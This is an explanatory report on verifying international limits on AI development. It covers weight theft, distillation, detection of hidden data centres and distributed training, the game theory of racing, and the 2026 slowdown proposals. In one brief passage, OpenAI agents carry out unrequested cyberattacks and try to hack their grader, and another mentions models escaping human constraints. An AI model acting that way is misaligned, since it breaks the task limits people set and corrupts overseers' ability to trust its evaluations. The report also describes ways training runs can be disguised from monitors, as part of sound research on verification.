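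Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows why a single figure can mislead. It beat the best American models in one test of web design, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within two weeks. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. A country could therefore nearly catch up in commercial software and still be well behind in the abilities that most worry security officials.

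The lag could grow if developers stopped publishing their best weights. Many of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could cut off much of the supply. Models already published would remain available, and people would need less and less hardware to use them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI of a year earlier.

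### Learning from a rival's outputs

Keeping weights private doesn't stop rivals from distilling a model, because they need only its answers. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. The saving is possible because someone else has already trained the original.

American companies say that Chinese developers distil their models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to distil its models too. Both companies compete with the developers they accused and want tighter controls on them, and outsiders can't easily check how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

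Distillation has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other work. A model that learns from another's answers may pick up common tasks more easily than rare and difficult ones, especially if the original refuses to help with them. Distillation also does little to help a model surpass the one it copies. An outside project can use it to stay close behind the leaders, but it would become less useful if they kept their best models for internal use.

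Companies can ban suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning. None of this works for open-weight models, whose users need no account.

### Stealing the weights

Theft would give an outside project the model itself, with no lag except the time it took to steal it. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND described five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

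1. Amateurs.
2. Skilled hackers working alone or in small groups.
3. Criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable intelligence agencies.
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations.

A company at the third level might protect its weights from terrorists but not from a determined great power. Nevo and colleagues thought companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need government help to do so.

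Known leaks have often involved people with permission to use the files, as at Los Alamos. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a version of a model made by the French company Mistral was leaked by an employee of one of its customers. Neither model was among the most advanced of its time. Two years later an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. He took technical documents rather than weights, but the case shows that a major AI company can fail to stop an employee from copying valuable files.

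The size of a model's weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If a developer could limit unexplained outgoing traffic to ten gigabytes a day, stealing the same terabyte would take more than three months, and security staff would have more time to notice. Compressing the file would shorten the theft, and an employee could avoid the limit by using a portable drive.

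Stolen weights are most useful to a state, which may have the data centres to run many copies of the model and the researchers to improve it. If the model could do AI research, even a few copies might help a small group find better methods, although the group would still lack the compute to test those methods at scale.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, considers these problems together in *The Closing Window*. He asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they all agreed that they should. He finds 15 ways this could happen, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

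| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of hardware | None | Existing chips spread too widely to find; new chips come from too many factories | Operators learn to fool monitoring devices |
| Weaker training thresholds | Better algorithms; new approaches that need less training | Training across many small clusters; failed restrictions on research | None |
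| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can survive without human help | None | None |
| Political obstacles | None | Dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to enforce the rules |

Barnett's ratings are judgements, but they follow a pattern. Governments can change a policy or replace a faulty monitoring device, and with enough effort they might recover hidden chips. But they can't make people forget a published method or be sure of retrieving every copy of a file.

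Several of these changes also make others harder to counter. For example, a project could avoid a limit on large clusters by training across many small ones. Regulators could respond by asking internet companies to look for unusual traffic between sites. But if better algorithms had also reduced the total compute needed, the project would need fewer clusters and produce less traffic to detect.

Limits on chips would weaken most once somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett uses this term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, greatly help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters too, by looking for forbidden work such as designing weapons or by checking that the chips ran only approved models.

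Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Even a government that had deleted them all might be unable to convince its rivals. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many different chips and saves earlier versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might have reconstructed the weights from physical signals that the hardware gave off. This would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer controls the building. South Africa's dismantled bombs left uranium that could be measured, but a deleted model leaves no such material, and a single hidden copy works as well as the original.

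Barnett does not estimate when any of these changes will become irreversible, and he thinks nobody can. Developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and no test reliably shows when a model could do AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor. He therefore wants governments to act early. A sceptic could reply that the same uncertainty makes expensive restrictions hard to justify now. Barnett tries to meet this objection by recommending steps he thinks would cost relatively little.

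Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he wants new chips to confirm their location, and he suggests that small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report dangerous capabilities and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps would make a later halt easier to enforce. Until then, they would do little to slow algorithmic progress and would not forbid a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

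## Whether a secret AI project would be found in time

Better algorithms make a secret AI project easier to run and to hide, because it needs fewer chips. A leading training run still takes a large building full of hot machines, and many people have to know about it, but a small run may leave few traces. Finding either kind of run helps only if other governments still have time to act.

### What a large data centre looks like from outside

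Electricity use is hard to hide. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists the power rating of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 100,000 American homes use.

Analysts already track data centres with computing power on the scale of 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing power of about 199,000 H100s, nearly twice as much of both as a site with 100,000 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger has somewhat less computing power than 100,000 H100s.

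The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for: a very large hall with a flat roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with big round fans. A similar hall with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Pictures taken over several months also show how fast construction is going, which does not always match the owner's announcements.

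Satellite images cannot show how many chips are inside a data centre or what the chips are doing. Even when analysts know a site well, which company is renting it is sometimes secret, according to Epoch AI's website, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Infrared images may reveal whether a building is in use. The satellite company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its heat images show activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, though SatVu sells the images and has an interest in praising them.

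Satellites become much less useful for finding data centres as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size could fit in a modest building, but the large cooling towers it needs would stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 200,000 square feet have a cooling tower. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

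The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not rule out a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

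*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that no single method would reliably find a data centre under the sea, but that several methods together would make one much harder to hide. The best time to look may be during construction, because satellites would be more likely to spot the building work than the finished site.

### Finding small sites from the electricity grid

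Parshall argues that electricity companies could find much smaller sites. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, use about 26 kilowatts including cooling. That is as much as 20 homes use, so an ordinary house could not plausibly account for it. Demand also barely falls at night, whereas most businesses use far less electricity when they are closed. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had such steady demand.

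Power companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and investigated where the two did not match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

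Grid data would not identify every AI site, so Parshall also calculated how many random inspections it would take to find one. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP used 131 small clusters, hidden among the 235,000 places in the United States that could hold one. Each visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster. The chance of missing every cluster in 5,300 visits would be (1 − 1/1,800)⁵³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Spread over two years, that is roughly 2,650 visits a year, compared with the 30,000 or so that America's workplace safety agency makes annually.

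A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 under Parshall's most pessimistic assumptions. All these figures hold only if inspectors recognise every cluster they visit. If they missed half, they would need about twice as many visits.

The method also covers only sites on the public grid, in a country whose meter readings the inspectors trust. It would therefore be more useful to a government policing its own territory than to a rival monitoring that territory from abroad.

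### Following the chips and the people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and developers may learn to train one model across many buildings, but every advanced chip comes from a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch.

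The simplest check is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind. They could start immediately if governments let them in. New chips could also report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 300 kilometres away. This works only if the chip can protect the secret key it uses to sign its replies, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security first.

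Existing records don't show the owner and location of every leading AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Much of the rest probably belongs to known companies too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each, though it is not evidence that any such site exists. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database that relies on satellite images and permits and covers only large sites. It had located only about 15 per cent of the chips.

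A secret data centre would also need electricians, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers and AI researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing these people and running sting operations against black-market chip dealers. Observers could notice if several leading researchers left their jobs or stopped publishing, which is what alerted Soviet physicists to the Manhattan Project. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that only two, both from MIRI, included monitoring where researchers work.

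Large projects are especially vulnerable to whistleblowers. If 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would sign a treaty like the one they propose only if many people were worried about AI. But a state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so each person's chance of reporting may be close to zero and is not independent of the others'. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed hidden for about 17 years.

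### Checking what known data centres are doing

A government could also run a secret project inside a data centre that everyone knows about. To rule this out, inspectors would need to account for almost all the computing done there. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 69 million hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run could be hidden if 8 per cent of a year's computing went unrecorded. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, less than 0.1 per cent would be enough.

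Harack, Trager and colleagues are fairly optimistic that inspectors could solve such problems. Their July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance*, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms might improve quickly, that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss, and that treaties might have to cover secret military uses. They still found that countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology.

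According to Harack and colleagues, whether countries could verify an AI agreement depends heavily on the kind of agreement. Countries could already verify a promise to pool resources for a shared AI project. A limit on AGI would require rules on what data centres compute. Countries could not yet verify such rules, but the researchers think they could after five years of serious effort. Even then, detailed rules on AI weapons would remain hard to check.

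Engineers would fit data centres with simple monitoring devices, examined by both sides, to check that the rules were being followed. The countries would also set up a data centre they both trusted, which could rerun samples of the declared work and report whether the results matched, without showing either side the other's code or data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Any one layer could reveal cheating if it worked fully, and using several together would compensate for failures in individual layers.

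| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Unsolved technical problems, and chip makers that some countries distrust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and rerun samples of it | The analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
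| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard to prove the findings to other countries |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement rather than a separate layer. Governments could start using the last three layers fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. The first three could probably be evaded until engineers have done much more research and testing.

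Kimpson, Baker and Graham have since tested one version of the sensor layer in simulation (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). During training, chips alternate about once a second between intense calculation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Running a finished model doesn't produce this rhythm. Their program follows the rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide, it recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

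They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with the disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

The false-alarm rate for the day-long test was 0.1 per cent, so inspectors watching 1,000 innocent sites would get about one false alarm a day, which they could probably investigate. But the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm.

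### Training spread over many small sites

Chips that train a model together normally sit in one building because they exchange so much data. Newer methods let separate groups of chips train copies of a model and combine their results less often, over ordinary internet connections. MIRI's draft treaty banned combining small clusters for a large training run. But clusters below the treaty's size limit did not have to register, so an inspector who found one might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

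MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes how the researcher Robi Rahman simulated such networks and found a loophole in the original limit, which counted only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered cluster could hold a much larger model than the drafters had intended. MIRI closed the loophole by adding the draft's 1,280-gigabyte memory limit.

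*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that, without the memory limit, unregistered hardware costing about $1.6 million could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need $31 million of hardware, and one of 10²⁶ would need $3.8 billion. Distributed training is so inefficient at the largest scale that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model no better than one trained in a single data centre with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

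MIRI's April summary said the memory limit would nearly double the cost of cheating. Rahman's paper, published the next month, puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both say the limit would force a cheater to use about five times as many sites. A rich government could easily pay 50 per cent more, so the extra sites are probably the bigger deterrent, since each one needs equipment, maintenance and staff who could reveal the project.

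These numbers depend heavily on extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman based the simulator's main estimates of lost efficiency on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to networks with up to 250 times as many. Making one assumption more cautious halves the useful compute of a network with 2,000 sites. Rahman estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 4,700 sites without the memory limit. Parshall used a revised version of the simulator and a faster network, and found that the run would need about 300 sites with the limit. The simulation is good evidence that a treaty has to address distributed training, but it is a poor guide to how many sites inspectors would be looking for.

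Rahman rates chip registers and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups. His model for the whistleblower programmes is the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. He rates chip registers and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against a state, and whistleblowing as weak. He thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little against either.

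### Why reassurance can also expose secrets

A country may find even reliable checks unacceptable, because the openness that proves its compliance may also make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, uses three warnings from the history of arms control to explain how the problem could become self-reinforcing.

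The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. An inspector in a data centre might learn where the bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its research.

Better monitoring technology can make governments less willing to share data, because it also makes spying easier. An analyst could combine harmless-looking reports on chip use with data on hiring and electricity to work out a laboratory's schedule. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might find in data that its rival has stored. If it responds by sharing less, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying and asks for more access.

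Daley also warns, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, that deciding how much verification is enough is a political choice. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it was worthless.

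Parshall cites a formula that helps explain why no single standard would satisfy everyone. A purely self-interested government cheats only if its chance of getting caught is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is what it would gain by cheating and *L* is what it would lose if caught. If the gain and loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it, but if the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must be 90 per cent. Governments disagree about how much AGI would be worth, so they will disagree about how many inspections they need.

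Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal only the answer to the agreed question and let the inspected country check what information has left the site. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues recommend is one attempt at this. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state, and that no procedure can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

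### Whether the warning would come soon enough

The easiest sites to find could also finish training fastest. The training times below assume H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed at a single site.

| Chips | Power before cooling | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 1 month | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 10 months | Satellites usually find it if nobody disguises it |
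| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1 month | 8 years | Looks like many other commercial buildings |
| 16 | 20 kW | 5 years | 500 years | Visible mainly in electricity records |

A site with 100,000 H100s could train a model within a month of opening, so observers would need to notice it during construction. If they had a 5 per cent chance of noticing it each month and began looking only when training started, they would probably miss it. If construction took a year and they watched from the start, they would have 13 months to notice it, and their chance would rise to 1 − 0.95¹³, or nearly half. Records of chip deliveries and building work can give more warning than a power meter installed later.

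Past violations often lasted much longer than a training run. After at least five years of illegal CFC-11 production, China could still limit the damage by closing the factories, but closing a data centre does not recover a model that somebody has already copied. Daley writes that detecting a run only after the model has been copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with a fast way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties the parties have agreed in advance.

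A long pause could leave less time to find a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would halt frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The world's stock of compute would keep growing during the halt, so a secret project that started later could reach the paused frontier faster. If the compute available to such a project doubled annually, a training run that would take 32 months at the start of the pause would take one month five years later. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the planning team had different intuitions about how likely a secret project would be to succeed, and that substantial uncertainty remains.

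### Tests that could settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and expert judgement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, lists 28 promising ways to check whether limits on research are being followed, including some for finding secret projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already called for exercises in which one team tries to defeat the checks.

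A useful first test would be to put power meters on several working data centres. The operators would switch between training and other work on a secret schedule, and some would try to disguise the training. If the detection rates reported by Kimpson and colleagues held up, inspectors would have a cheap way to monitor known sites.

Hidden sites need a different test. An electricity company could add loads of known size to its network and see how many its analysts found, and how soon. A trusted team could leave some chips off a trial register to see whether auditors noticed. Speed of detection matters as much as the percentage found. If analysts regularly located disguised sites of 10,000 chips within a few months, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be risky. If they usually took more than a year, a treaty would have to rely much more on registering chips before anyone could hide them.

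Rival countries would trust the results more if they ran the tests together. Daley suggests keeping sensitive methods secret but publishing the conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. An international group of seismologists did similar work for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on a treaty, but it took two decades. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

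## Whether rival states would race or hold back

Inspectors can only check an agreement that rival governments are willing to sign. People who doubt that they would sign one usually argue that "if we stop, they will build it". They usually mean both that a rival would carry on whatever anyone else did and that everyone else should therefore carry on too. The second claim is a matter of game theory, while the first depends mostly on what the rival believes. The events of 2026 offer some evidence about those beliefs.

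### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. So both confess, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. An ordinary arms race works the same way, and stopping it requires something outside the game, such as an enforceable treaty, to change the incentives.

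In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately can both last as outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on what each hunter expects.

Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt. In his March 2026 example, a country that builds superintelligence first has a 50 per cent chance of causing human extinction and otherwise shapes the new world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and the new order is a compromise between them.

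Suppose the country values its own order at 1, extinction at 0 and the shared order at *s*. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and going slowly too is worth 0.9*s*, so holding back is better if *s* is more than about 0.56. If the country values the shared order exactly halfway between its own order and the rival's, holding back is better as long as it values the rival's order at more than about 0.11.

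The table shows the other outcomes for a country that values the rival's order at 0.5 and the shared order at 0.75, assuming each side is equally likely to win if both rush.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does best by doing the same as its rival. If it is unsure what the rival will do, holding back is the better choice with these numbers when the rival is more than 46 per cent likely to hold back too.

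Rushing can be a mistake even when the rival rushes because, as Carlsmith points out, a second project may add to the danger. If both countries finished their systems and the two could fail independently, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Joining the race would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 for staying out.

The example leaves out the harm that waiting could do. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. He calculates that if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years but perhaps not for decades.

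### What happens when a government doubts the risk

The result changes if a government thinks the danger is small, because it will then rush whatever its rival does. Suppose it puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent if either state rushes and 1 per cent if both hold back. With the same values as before, rushing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.95, and holding back is worth 0.74. Against a rival that rushes, rushing is worth 0.71 and holding back 0.48.

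This player would still slightly prefer mutual slowness (worth 0.74) to a race (worth 0.71), so it might sign a treaty it could enforce. But if it thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, a race would be worth 0.81 to it, so it would refuse to sign. Carlsmith warns that one player like this can make the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

The more a government values a shared order, the less risk it needs to see in rushing before it holds back. Suppose going slowly always cut the risk to a fifth, and the rival was going slowly too. A government that valued the shared order at 0.75 would then hold back only if it put the risk of rushing above about 29 per cent. If it valued the shared order at 0.95, the threshold would be about 6 per cent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a large survey led by Katja Grace, in which the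 median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5 to 10 per cent. A government that shared this view might hold back if it could tolerate a compromise with its rival, but probably not if it badly wanted to win.

A government's view of the order its rival would establish therefore matters as much as its view of the risk. A democracy that considered permanent dictatorship almost as bad as extinction would have reason to rush even at Carlsmith's original odds. He thinks advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss this concern.

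### Races with more teams

The danger also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know about one another. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level that team chose.

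A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The runner-up will try to win if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.8 if enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

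If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), capped at 1. This formula and the table below assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
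| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A race with more teams is more dangerous because the leading team is usually less far ahead. The danger also grows when teams can see each other's progress, since a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety.

This result may not apply to inspections, because the teams in the model cannot stop, make a treaty or check one another's precautions. They learn only how strong their rivals are. In a stag hunt, learning that a rival is keeping its promise makes holding back more attractive. Real inspectors would probably learn both how strong a country is and whether it is complying, since a count of its chips reveals both.

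### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which AI models improve. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

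Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also said that pacing progress did not mean halting training, so even if fully adopted, his plan would have been much weaker than MIRI's draft treaty.

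Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him, Smith reports. According to Leicht and Singer, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace automated AI development. President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. A government that doubted the risk and expected to win would reason roughly this way.

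China's government objected to the motives behind Amodei's AI slowdown plan. He had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. The commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

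The Chinese critics are right that Amodei's plan requires trust from a country it is also meant to weaken. But they object to American chip controls and American leadership, so their objections don't show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

Other Chinese statements treat loss of control as a real danger. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. An essay in a party journal is better evidence of what officials may believe than a comment from an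 independent academic, but it doesn't oblige any Chinese company to slow down.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

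The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Waiting before using a new model for research would have a larger effect. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve that model's successors, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

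| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

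The six-week delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time that its competitors could use. It is weaker evidence about governments, because Anthropic waited voluntarily and nobody can stop it from changing its mind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first.

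Lifland disagrees. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

This strategy suits a stag hunt, because it gives the rival a reason to expect cooperation and limits the harm from misjudging the rival. But if the American lead is 6 to 12 months, three months of fruitless talks could use up a quarter to a half of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different criticism, that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

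### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two US-China agreements on AI, one to hold a dialogue about its risks and benefits and one to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both agreements. Neither government's statement limits what either country may build.

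The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Trump-Xi summit produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave AI regulation as it was.

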